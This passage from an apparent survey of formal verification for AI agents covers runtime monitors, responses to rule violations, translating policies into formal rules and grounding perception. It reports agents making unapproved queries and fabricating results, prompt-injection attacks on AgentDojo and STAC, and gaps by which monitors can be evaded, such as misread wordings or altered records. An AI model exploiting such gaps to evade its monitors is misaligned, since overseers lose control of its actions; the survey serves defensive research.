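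In one test, five specialized agents queried a US government database of drug labels. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval, which did not carry over to a new session. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 final answers were correct in both conditions. Average running time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE, largely because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

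Tether, the rule-based monitor for coding agents, also tracks data flow. Sistla and colleagues prove that its rules maintain their invariants over sequences of any length.

The main results come from different tests, so they do not rank the monitors:

| Monitor | Rules can refer to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An event and conditions on it | 62–86% conformance in *Soteria*'s airline tests |
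| Winston and colleagues | One call and facts from the conversation | Invalid changes fell from about half of all attempted changes to 29% |
| VeriGuard | One action and facts about it | No successful attacks on Agent Security Bench |
| VIGIL | Order of events and shared values | Found 95.8% of violations in 152 labelled runs; 89.6% of its reports were correct |
| Soteria | Order of events and origin of values | No violations of its formulas in 207 tasks |
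| FORGE | Influence among events, across several agents | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden instructions |

Winston and colleagues' agent also made fewer correct changes, and its overall success rate rose only slightly. VIGIL's developers tested it on another 216 runs of published agent add-ons and confirmed 34 violations, including one caused by a defect in NVIDIA's specifications. Because they replaced external programs with stand-ins, this study tested detection more than live intervention.

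Palumbo and colleagues also compared two rulebooks on AgentDojo with the same monitor. The first blocked almost any consequential action after the agent had read untrusted content. The second checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from. Both kept the attack success rate below 1%. In runs without attacks, agents completed 33.2% of tasks under the first rulebook and 62.5% under the second, compared with 83.7% without FORGE. The choice of rules therefore greatly affected usefulness, and even the second rulebook prevented many legitimate tasks.

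The formal check itself takes little time. In FORGE's airline tests, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

### What happens after a violation

A monitor that detects a violation still has to decide how much to stop. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaging over four types of attack:

| Response | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
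| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Warn the agent and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

With only a warning, the language model can still carry out the attack, and sometimes does. Combining a warning with a block works best because the block stops the harmful call and the warning gives the agent enough information to finish the legitimate part of the task.

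Escalation to a person suits cases that the rules cannot settle, such as an unusually large payment that may be genuine. Constant escalation is less useful because people who approve hundreds of routine calls are likely to stop reading them.

### Duties to act

Blocking works for prohibitions but not for duties, because an agent that neglects a duty may never propose a call that could be blocked. For example, a monitor can block a write if the agent has not looked at the folder first, but it has nothing to block if the agent never reads the file back afterwards, as a Toolathlon rule requires. VIGIL checks such duties when the run ends, which is too late to prevent a violation.

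Soteria's plans help with required follow-up actions, because Dafny can prove that every path to a successful end includes them. The monitor also checks for unfulfilled duties when the task finishes. The proof covers only the plan, which the language model may not follow. In Soteria's stricter mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan permits at each point, and the system prompts it to continue if it stops early. This prevents the agent from doing something else, but it can't force the language model to produce the right call.

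Designers can sometimes replace a duty with a prohibition. The clinic could forbid the assistant to close a case while a notification is outstanding, though the assistant might then leave the case open forever. If there were also a deadline, the monitor could alert a member of staff when it passed. The most reliable solution is to take the duty away from the language model by making the only tool that can disclose a record without consent also send the notification.

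### Commercial services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers companies a monitor of this kind, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which it announced in December 2025. A gateway outside the agent checks the agent's tool calls against rules written in Cedar. The proofs about Cedar itself do not show that a company has written the right rules.

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes a newer service that AWS has released in preview. Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations unless a team allows it. A language model drafts rules from materials such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks the rules for conflicts and for ways the agent could reach resources it should not. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have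 blocked. Greenlight enforces the approved rules at the AgentCore gateway or in a sandbox, so the agent cannot alter them.

Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow airline policies. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. AWS has not yet added support for systems with several agents.

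*The economics of AI verification* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), published on AWS's site, says that automated reasoning "controls agent actions with full coverage" at a fraction of the cost of manual checking. "Full coverage" is a fair description of what a solver can do with a formal rule, but it does not extend to whatever the rule or the monitor leaves out.

Suppose an airline forbids its agent to issue a refund of more than $500. A solver could prove that the gateway blocks every such call. The agent might still issue two refunds of $400 to the same customer if the rule considers only one call at a time. It might issue a larger refund through a payment tool that is not connected to the gateway. It could also promise the customer $1,000 in the chat without calling any tool.

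## Obtaining formal rules from written policies and judged cases

Before a solver can prove that a gateway blocks every refund above $500, someone must turn the airline's refund policy into a formula. If the formula misstates the policy, the proof is still valid, but for a rule the airline never adopted. Further verification won't reveal the error, because it only checks the system against the formula.

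The clinic's emergency exception, for instance, can lift the consent rule alone or the duty to notify as well. The position of one "unless" decides which:

- "Do not disclose a record without consent unless a life is in danger. Notify the patient of any disclosure without consent."
- "Do not disclose a record without consent, and notify the patient of any disclosure without consent, unless a life is in danger."

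Let u mean that the assistant discloses a record without consent, e that a life is in danger, and n that it notifies the patient. Both drafts allow u only if e is true. The notification rules differ:

first draft: u → n

second draft: (u ∧ ¬e) → n

Both formulas are well formed, and neither contradicts the consent rule. They give different results when, in an emergency, the assistant sends an unconscious patient's record to a hospital and never tells the patient. This violates the first formula but satisfies the second.

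Experts have usually written such formulas by hand, and Soteria's developers still had to correct some of theirs. Since language models became good at writing code, researchers have increasingly used them to translate written policies into formulas, a process called autoformalization.

### Translating a document and checking the translation

AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which checks a chatbot's statements about a policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it builds a set of formal rules from a document:

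1. A program splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each one into variables and rules for an SMT solver.
2. If a rule is malformed, the program returns it to the language model with the error.
3. The program combines the results and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
4. The customer can then inspect the rules in structured English, run tests and correct mistakes. This step is optional.

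When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver checks whether the translations are logically equivalent, so translations can agree even if worded differently. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three agree. Otherwise it reports an ambiguity and gives a situation in which one translation is true and another is false.

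If the translations agree, the solver compares them with the rules. The answer is "valid" if it follows from the rules and premises, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can get in, and the chatbot wrongly says no. The 40% senior discount, a $10 fee and 10% tax bring the price to $35.75, but the senior can also buy credits for 60 cents each that are worth a dollar at the gate. Using credits reduces the discount to 25%, but the total still falls to about $35.34. The solver finds this option and returns "satisfiable". Two Claude models that An and colleagues asked to judge the chatbot's answer both called it valid.

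The solver can answer this correctly only if the rules about credits are correct. Agreement between translations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models trained on similar text may misread a sentence in the same way.

### What "up to 99%" refers to

An and colleagues measure how often the service wrongly approves an answer:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

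They tested it on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents, and ran each pair three times. Nobody had corrected the rules that the service extracted from the documents. The table compares the service with a version that translates each answer only once and with three language models that judge the answers directly:

| Method | Answers approved | Wrongly approved | Soundness | Correct approvals | Correct answers approved |
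|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations must agree | 179 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| One translation | 344 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three judges must agree | 396 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |

The service approved only 179 of 1,689 answers (10.6%). The rest include answers it rejected as wrong and answers it left undecided, which the paper does not report separately. Of these unapproved answers, 962 were correct and should have been approved.

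The soundness figure is high partly because the service approves few answers. A program that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the score and say that it should be read alongside the share of correct answers approved. They argue that a company running a chatbot mainly wants to know how likely a request is to get a wrong approval. For someone who has just received an approval, the more useful figure is the 94.4% of approvals that were correct, since about one in 18 was wrong.

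AWS is less careful in its advertising. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", and the company repeated the figure in June 2026. AWS's *Prove It, Part 2* explains the figure as meaning that over 99% of the answers the service flagged as valid were in fact valid. It refers readers to the paper for the method, but the paper's table gives 94.4% for this measure. The figure above 99% is for soundness, a different measure. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, because the service failed to approve many correct answers.

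Human review of the rules seems to help considerably. In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of work raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The study had only 62 tests, and the reviewers had used about two thirds of them while correcting the rules.

One mistake found in the translation involved an exception. Under the policy, passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund, but a later passage lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The translation turned both passages into unconditional rules, so a passenger who was denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. A solver can detect this kind of error because the resulting rules contradict each other.

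Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it, a question the airline has to decide.

### Turning an agent's instructions into Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate rules about an agent's actions rather than a chatbot's answers. Their program takes the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and a policy document, and produces rules in Cedar, AWS's access-control language. One language model drafts the rules, and Cedar's tools check them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. These checks do not establish whether the rules match the original text, so another language model judges that.

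The test used a synthetic policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had already formalized 23 of these rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues say their program covers more than 23, but do not give a number. Their appendix lists 39 prohibitions, 19 citing the policy and 20 the code of Hong and colleagues' server. One prohibition can cover several policy rules, so the claim may be true, but the list does not confirm it.

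Mondl and two colleagues replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for medical-records agents, to check which ones the Cedar rules would have blocked. The rules would have blocked all 99 runs in which an agent given adversarial prompts tried to write to a patient's record. Sondera, their employer, calls these write attempts "unsafe" in a press release (2026).

On ordinary tasks, however, the rules also blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write. A single rule against all writing would have done just as well on the adversarial runs, so the 99 blocks don't show that the rules can distinguish harmful writes from legitimate ones. Two of the rules forbid writing until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. A live agent could respond to a block by asking for confirmation and trying again, but this can't happen in a recorded run.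 Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many legitimate tasks an agent could still complete.

The published rules also show how translation can change a policy. The instruction to retrieve only the data needed became a ban on requesting more than 50 results at once. A proof that a system follows this rule would show only that it stays within 50 results per request, a limit that does not appear in the policy. In another case, the policy forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user has said it is. A rule copied from the server code forbids any priority other than "stat", the medical term for urgent. Together, these rules block every routine order that states its priority. A check for contradictions would miss this, because urgent orders can satisfy both rules.

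The translation also leaves out requirements that depend on judging what the agent writes, such as not claiming a task is complete without checking. A proof that the agent follows the Cedar rules would not show that it meets these requirements.

Some tools look more directly for errors of meaning. *AutoCedar* (2026) builds short target policies from a document's individual sentences, then checks the final policy against them. If sentences conflict, it sends them back for review instead of letting Cedar's prohibitions automatically override its permissions. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates requirements for medical devices several times and uses disagreements between the translations to find ambiguous wording. This method would miss a misreading of the clinic's "unless" if every translation made it.

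### Which logic the text needs

A translation can also fail because the formal language cannot express what the text means. The AWS service uses if-then rules with arithmetic but has no operators for obligation or time. Such rules are enough for many questions about refunds, but legislation often needs more.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, read through the EU's main law on AI and identified the kinds of logic that its wording calls for:

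| Wording or rule in the Act | What it expresses | Suitable logic |
|---|---|---|
| "shall", "shall not" | Obligation and prohibition | Standard deontic logic |
| Correct a system that breaks the rules | Contrary-to-duty obligation | Dyadic deontic logic |
| "Providers … shall" | A duty of a particular agent | Logic of agency |
| "have reason to consider" | Belief | Epistemic logic |
| "Before placing … on the market" | Order in time | Temporal logic |
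| "unless and in so far as" | Exception | Logic with defeasible rules |
| "strictly necessary" | A matter of degree | Fuzzy logic |

A formal version of a single sentence may have to represent several things at once. Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires providers who believe, or have reason to believe, that a high-risk system breaks the rules to correct, disable or withdraw it immediately. The formula has to represent the breach, the provider who has the duty, and what that provider believes or has reason to believe. If it mentioned only whether the system broke the rules, it would require action from a provider with no reason to suspect a breach, and would not require it when a provider had good reason to suspect a breach that had not occurred.

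Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded the list of prohibited AI practices and some contrary-to-duty obligations in Isabelle, and its automated tools reasoned about them correctly. Adding agents was harder, and one extension of dyadic deontic logic could assign duties to flexible groups of agents but handled contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. Lawniczak and Benzmüller have not yet tested logics for belief, time, exceptions or degrees. Fuzzy logic could represent "strictly necessary" as a number between 0 and 1, but someone would still have to choose the number for each case.

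A less expressive logic is sometimes a better choice for a language model. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested four logics on 103 short arguments, 47 of which used reasoning typical of bioethics. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal is not an autonomous decision, so the reason to treat the patient prevails.

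A language model translated each argument, and Isabelle tried to prove that the conclusion followed from the premises and explanation. If the proof failed, the language model could revise the explanation up to three times. The best combination was GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, which succeeded in 77.67% of cases. Translations into two more expressive dyadic logics were more prone to syntax errors. First-order logic, which has no built-in notion of obligation, did best on commonsense reasoning, while the deontic logics did better on ethics.

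These success rates do not measure how faithful the translations were. The language model could make a proof succeed by adding a missing premise, even one that the original argument did not intend.

### Learning a principle from cases

Some ethical judgments are not written down in any policy. A clinic's ethicists may agree about particular disclosures without being able to state a general rule. Inductive logic programming takes examples with known answers and searches for logical rules that give those answers.

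Anderson and Anderson's GenEth, presented in 2014, applies this to ethical dilemmas. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that GenEth first identifies the ethically relevant features of a situation, such as possible harm to a patient. Each feature creates a duty to minimize or maximize it. Ethicists then say which of two actions is preferable in particular cases. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), GenEth and two related systems, for medical dilemmas and eldercare, learn the relation supersedes(A1, A2), meaning that action A1 is preferable to A2.

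Suppose the clinic used this method to decide when to disclose a record without consent. In this invented example, ethicists score each action from −2 to 2 on preventing harm and on protecting privacy. The table shows the score for disclosing minus the score for withholding:

| Case | Preventing harm | Protecting privacy | Ethicists' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital needs an unconscious patient's allergies | +4 | −2 | Disclose |
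| A relative asks about a missed routine vaccination | +1 | −2 | Withhold |
| An employer is curious about an employee's health | 0 | −4 | Withhold |

One principle that fits all three cases is that A1 supersedes A2 if either of these conditions holds:

- A1 is better at preventing harm by at least 2 points.
- A1 is better at protecting privacy by at least 1 point and worse at preventing harm by no more than 1.

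*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes GenEth's principles as lists of lists of integers. For example, the lists could be (2, −4) and (−1, 1), where each number is the lowest acceptable difference on one duty. The −4 imposes no limit because the difference cannot be lower than that.

A person can read this principle, and a program can use it to explain a decision by showing how two actions compare on each duty. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz later connected GenEth to a simulator of Nao robots, in which a robot had to choose among six actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer.

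The learning method selected the principle because it agrees with the ethicists on all three cases, so this agreement is not evidence that the principle will handle other cases correctly. To get that evidence, the clinic would need to compare the principle's choices with ethicists' judgments on new cases, preferably including ethicists who did not supply the original judgments.

### Misread text and missing cases

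The principle allows disclosure if it is better at preventing harm by at least 2 points, but a threshold of 3 or 4 would fit the three cases equally well. If a patient had a serious but not life-threatening infection and the difference was 2, only the 2-point threshold would allow disclosure. Narrowing the choice would require more cases near the boundary, since all three thresholds allow disclosure in obvious emergencies.

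The list of duties can also be incomplete. Suppose one unconscious patient has never expressed a view about disclosure, while another has explicitly refused it. If ethicists score only harm and privacy, and give both cases the same scores, any principle based on those scores must treat the cases alike. It therefore can't fit both cases if the ethicists reach different verdicts, and this conflict shows that something is missing from the list. If nobody includes a patient who refused, the omission may go unnoticed.

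Errors in translating a written policy are usually easier to trace than errors in principles learned from judged cases. A reviewer can compare each formula with the sentence it came from, and the text shows what its authors agreed to. Learned principles have no source sentence to check, and the verdicts behind them may reflect the views of the people who gave them. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* contrasts GenEth's reliance on experts with MIT's Moral Machine, which collects the public's views on dilemmas. A larger group of judges can still be unrepresentative, and its majority can be wrong.

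Even a perfect translation of a written policy would preserve the policy's gaps. Judged cases can expose a gap if they include a situation the policy doesn't cover, and they can also expose a misreading of the policy. In the clinic example, a solver could find the emergency disclosure on which the two notification rules disagree, and a manager could say which verdict the clinic intended. For the learned principle, a solver could find a case where thresholds of 2 and 3 give different verdicts, and the ethicists could judge it.

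AWS's service now combines written policies with judged cases. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that works out how to change a set of rules so that it passes the customer's tests. This can correct a rule based on a misread sentence if a test covers it. But if the tests are unrepresentative, the changed rules may pass them and still give the wrong answer elsewhere, as a principle learned from too few cases would.

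## Connecting the rules' terms to what the system perceives

A rule can state exactly what the clinic meant and still fail because the system has the facts wrong. "Never disclose a record without consent" protects patients only if something correctly determines whether a patient has consented. Grounding means determining from real inputs whether a predicate is true, and some terms are much harder to ground than others:

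| Term in the rule | How the clinic's system could determine it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Consent is less than 365 days old" | Read a date from the database | A clerk forgot to record a withdrawal |
| "This message gives consent" | Run a classifier on the text | The classifier misreads an ambiguous sentence |
| "This reply manipulates the patient" | Run a classifier trained on people's judgments | People disagree about what counts as manipulation |

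The clinic can measure how often a consent classifier is wrong by asking patients what they meant, but for manipulation it must first decide whose judgment counts. Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 replies and disagree about 100. A classifier that always matches the first reviewer has an error rate of 0% by that reviewer's labels and 10% by the second's. Drechsler and Plump's program relies on supplied labels, so it can prefer a manipulative action if someone has mislabelled it.

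Designers can sometimes replace a moral term with one that is easier to check, such as "states a deadline that isn't in the database". But a rule that uses the narrower term would miss a reply that manipulates patients by exploiting their fears.

### Two violations a day

Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 10,000 requests for records a day, and 2% of them lack consent. A classifier wrongly reports consent in 1% of those cases. A monitor then blocks every disclosure for which the classifier reports no consent. The number of violations that get through is:

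10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 a day

That is about 730 a year, even if the clinic has a valid proof of the monitor's logic, because the proof guarantees only that the monitor blocks the other 198 requests.

The classifier can also wrongly report that consent is missing. If it does so in 1% of the 9,800 legitimate requests, the monitor blocks 98 of them, so about a third of all blocked requests are legitimate. A stricter classifier would let fewer violations through but block more legitimate requests. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a classifier that always reported consent would be 98% accurate and still let all 200 violations through.

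The 1% is also an average over ordinary messages. Someone who finds a wording that the classifier misreads can use it every time.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) generalizes this calculation to systems that act over many steps. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a classifier reports each answer for each true answer. The paper combines this table with the controller to build a probabilistic model, then calculates how likely the system is to satisfy a rule in temporal logic.

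### From metres to network inputs

Some terms have exact definitions but reach the neural network in a different form. An engineer may state a rule in metres, while the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the network with proofs about the rest of the system.

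Their example is a car on a straight road that extends 3 metres either side of the centre line. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and its speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's position to within 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The network must satisfy this property whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre:

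|c + 2x − y| < 1.25

In their model of the car, the next position equals c + 2x − y, plus an error of at most 0.75 from the two sensor readings and at most 1 from the change in the wind. The total is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, so the car stays on the road. The full proof has three parts:

1. Any controller with this property keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that satisfies a corresponding property on its own inputs also satisfies the property in metres.
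3. The trained network satisfies the property on its own inputs.

Proof assistants are good at the first part, and neural network verifiers at the third. The embedding gap lies in the second part. Here the conversion is (x + 4)/8, so readings from −3.25 to 3.25 metres become inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625. Suppose an engineer forgot to add the 4 and checked inputs from −0.40625 to 0.40625. Those inputs correspond to positions from −7.25 to −0.75 metres. The verifier could return a valid proof that did not cover the car at the centre of the road or anywhere to one side of it.

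The Vehicle tool prevents this kind of mistake by having the engineer write the property once, in metres, along with the conversion. Vehicle then generates the queries for the verifier, a loss function for training, and a version for the proof assistant Agda. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translations for training and verification are correct, but they have not proved this for the export to Agda. The tool also records a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops being accepted if someone retrains the network.

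The clinic could use Vehicle if a network received the age of a consent form as a fraction of a year. Daggitt and colleagues say their method is not easy to apply to language or vision, which lack clear criteria for correctness, so it would not help with a term like "this message gives consent". Even the car's proof assumes that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. If the car estimated its position from camera images, someone would have to justify that assumption for a second network, the one that processes the images.

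### Measuring perception errors

Engineers can estimate how often each error occurs instead of assuming a maximum error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

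They ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers. For the aircraft's heading, divided into three ranges, the results were:

| True range | Network reports range 0 | Range 1 | Range 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and network in a model of the aircraft. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the centre line. The size of this error model does not depend on the number of weights in the network, so the method avoids the main obstacle to verifying large networks. However, it gives a probability rather than a proof that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway.

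The percentages are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the final probability. Suppose the clinic's classifier made 10 errors on 1,000 test messages that lacked consent. A 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly one to four violations a day.

A confidence interval doesn't help if the test data are unrepresentative. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions do not change. Suppose 190 of the clinic's 200 daily requests without consent are in English, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10 are in Polish, with an error rate of 10.5%. The average error rate is 1%, or two violations a day. If the clinic took over a practice with mostly Polish-speaking patients, and all 200 requests were in Polish, there would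 be 21 violations a day.

Errors can also persist from one estimate to the next. If each estimate had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of ten wrong estimates in a row would be one in ten billion. But if low sun caused all the errors, the camera might produce ten in a row whenever the aircraft turned west. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore uses a separate error model for each environmental condition. This helps only with conditions that the engineers have identified and sampled. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that validates the guarantees in an offline deployment setting.

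Another option is to act only on inputs that pass an extra check. For TaxiNet, 82.1% of the images passed such a check. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures it stops or switches to a safe mode. The clinic's assistant could similarly ask patients to clarify unclear messages.

### Using a second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a second neural network as a predicate. Their example is the rule that a self-driving car must slow down at a stop sign. Nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a stop sign, but engineers can train a network g to detect one. The property of the driving network f then becomes:

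if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can encode both networks as constraints and search for an image x on which the second network, g, detects a stop sign but the driving network, f, does not slow the car. If the verifier proves that no such image exists, f slows the car whenever g detects a sign. The proof does not show that g detects every sign, so if both networks miss signs covered in snow, the car can drive past one without violating the property.

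Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the two networks on different data, preferably with different architectures. They suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply reference networks. Every manufacturer would then use the same definition of a stop sign but would also share the reference networks' blind spots.

They tested the method on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The networks were tiny, with three hidden layers of 12 units or fewer in the tests of this kind of property. The verifier proved the property for every traffic-sign network. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one that timed out.

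Xie and colleagues attribute the success with traffic signs to the low resolution, but the property may have been trivially true because a second network never detected its sign. Otherwise the result would be surprising, since the property covers every possible input, including random noise, and separately trained networks would have to never disagree on any of them. Xie and colleagues do not report how accurate these networks were, so the results cannot rule out this explanation.

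A second network can also restrict a check to realistic inputs. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and ignored images that it reproduced badly. The counterexamples they examined looked like noise without this filter, but some looked like handwritten digits when it was used, which are much more useful to an engineer looking for faults.

### Language models that extract facts

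A language model can ground many terms without a separate classifier for each. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge recorded runs of AI agents. The model breaks the user's instructions into small factual questions. Ordinary code answers the questions it can from structured data, such as prices, and the language model answers the rest. The system then writes the facts and rules in Dafny, and Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy the rules.

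In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if they fly, the hotel stay must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget, but the stay starts a day before the flight arrives, so the solver rejects the booking.

The example also contains a translation error. The formal rule requires check-in on or after the day of arrival, when it should require check-in on that day. A hotel booking from 20 March would satisfy the rule but leave the traveller without a room for the first four nights.

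Zhou and colleagues compared their method with a plain language-model judge and with a judge that could write and run Python scripts. All three used Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the average accuracy for runs by seven agents:

| Test | Plain judge | Judge with Python | Facts combined by solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour (Agent-SafetyBench) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Following users' constraints (VitaBench) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
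| Fabricated results (Deceivers) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

They report an average gain of 16.6% over a plain judge. Gains for individual agents ranged from about 5 to 31 percentage points. The gain was largest for fabricated results, perhaps because questions such as "did the tool return an error?" have clear answers in the record.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of three language models, including the one that served as the judge. No people labelled the runs for this comparison. If the three models made the same mistakes about what counts as unsafe, a judge that also made them would score higher than one that did not.

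The results also don't show how much the solver contributed, because the main comparison did not include a version that extracted the same facts and combined them in Python. A correct Python script would reach the same verdict from the same facts and rules, so the gain may come mostly from asking smaller questions. Zhou and colleagues argue that Dafny can prove properties for all inputs, whereas Python scripts check only specific executions, but a judge of one recorded run has only one set of facts to check.

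Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes chooses the wrong questions or gives wrong answers. They describe the method as immune to persuasion because the solver receives only facts, not the agent's explanations. This is true of the solver, but the language model still reads text that the agent may have written, which could mislead it.

### Rules that depend on the record

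Many rules depend on earlier events, such as whether a user approved a payment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests such rules on existing collections of recorded agent runs. The researchers wrote five general rules that require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, makes a payment, sends data out or changes a device's settings. They then replayed the runs through a monitor.

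The runs came from AgentDojo, with its hidden instructions, and from STAC, which contains attacks built from individually harmless steps. R-Judge is a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor flagged these shares of the runs:

| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 123 | 29.3% |
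| Attacks in STAC | 483 | 71.8% |
| Unsafe records in R-Judge | 301 | 23.6% |
| Safe records in R-Judge | 270 | 16.3% |

The false alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking, so the researchers recommend using these rules only to select runs for human review. The monitor's logic was not the problem, since four monitoring programs, including one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks.

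Some of the errors came from grounding. The researchers classified tools by looking for keywords in their names, and the results exactly matched their hand labels for 47 of 54 tools. In an early version, the string "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% without changing the logical rules.

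A larger problem was that the records rarely contained approvals. The 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained none, because the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later. A rule that forbids payments without approval therefore flags every payment, as a list of forbidden words would. None of the three collections records the time of each event, so researchers cannot use them to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

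Approvals are not inherently hard to record. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs show the user giving permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks a monitor would catch.

More detailed records made the rules more precise. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the researchers replaced the general payment rule with one that flags only payments to recipients missing from earlier account data. This reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70% of successful attacks. The new rule relies on accurate records, so an attacker who can alter them may be able to make a forbidden payment look legitimate.

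Records can also be wrong without an attacker. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, developed a logic for working out which properties a monitor can still check when events go missing, repeat, arrive out of order or contain errors. If the clinic's log reversed the order of a disclosure and a withdrawal of consent, the monitor would report a false violation if the disclosure actually came first, and miss a real one if the withdrawal did. Reordering wouldn't affect the rule "never send a record to an employer", but a missing event could still hide a violation.

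Even a complete and accurate log of tool calls would not reveal every kind of harm. Roughly 29% of the STAC attacks are harmful only because of their text, and many of the unsafe R-Judge records involve misinformation or dangerous advice. A monitor that checks only tool names, recipients and approvals cannot distinguish an email telling a patient to take ten times the prescribed dose from one confirming an appointment.

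## Limits of proof and proposals for system-wide guarantees

A proof that rules out harm from what an assistant writes would have to cover the whole system, including how its words and actions affect people. Some researchers argue that such proofs are out of reach for mathematical reasons, while others have proposed a way to build them.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

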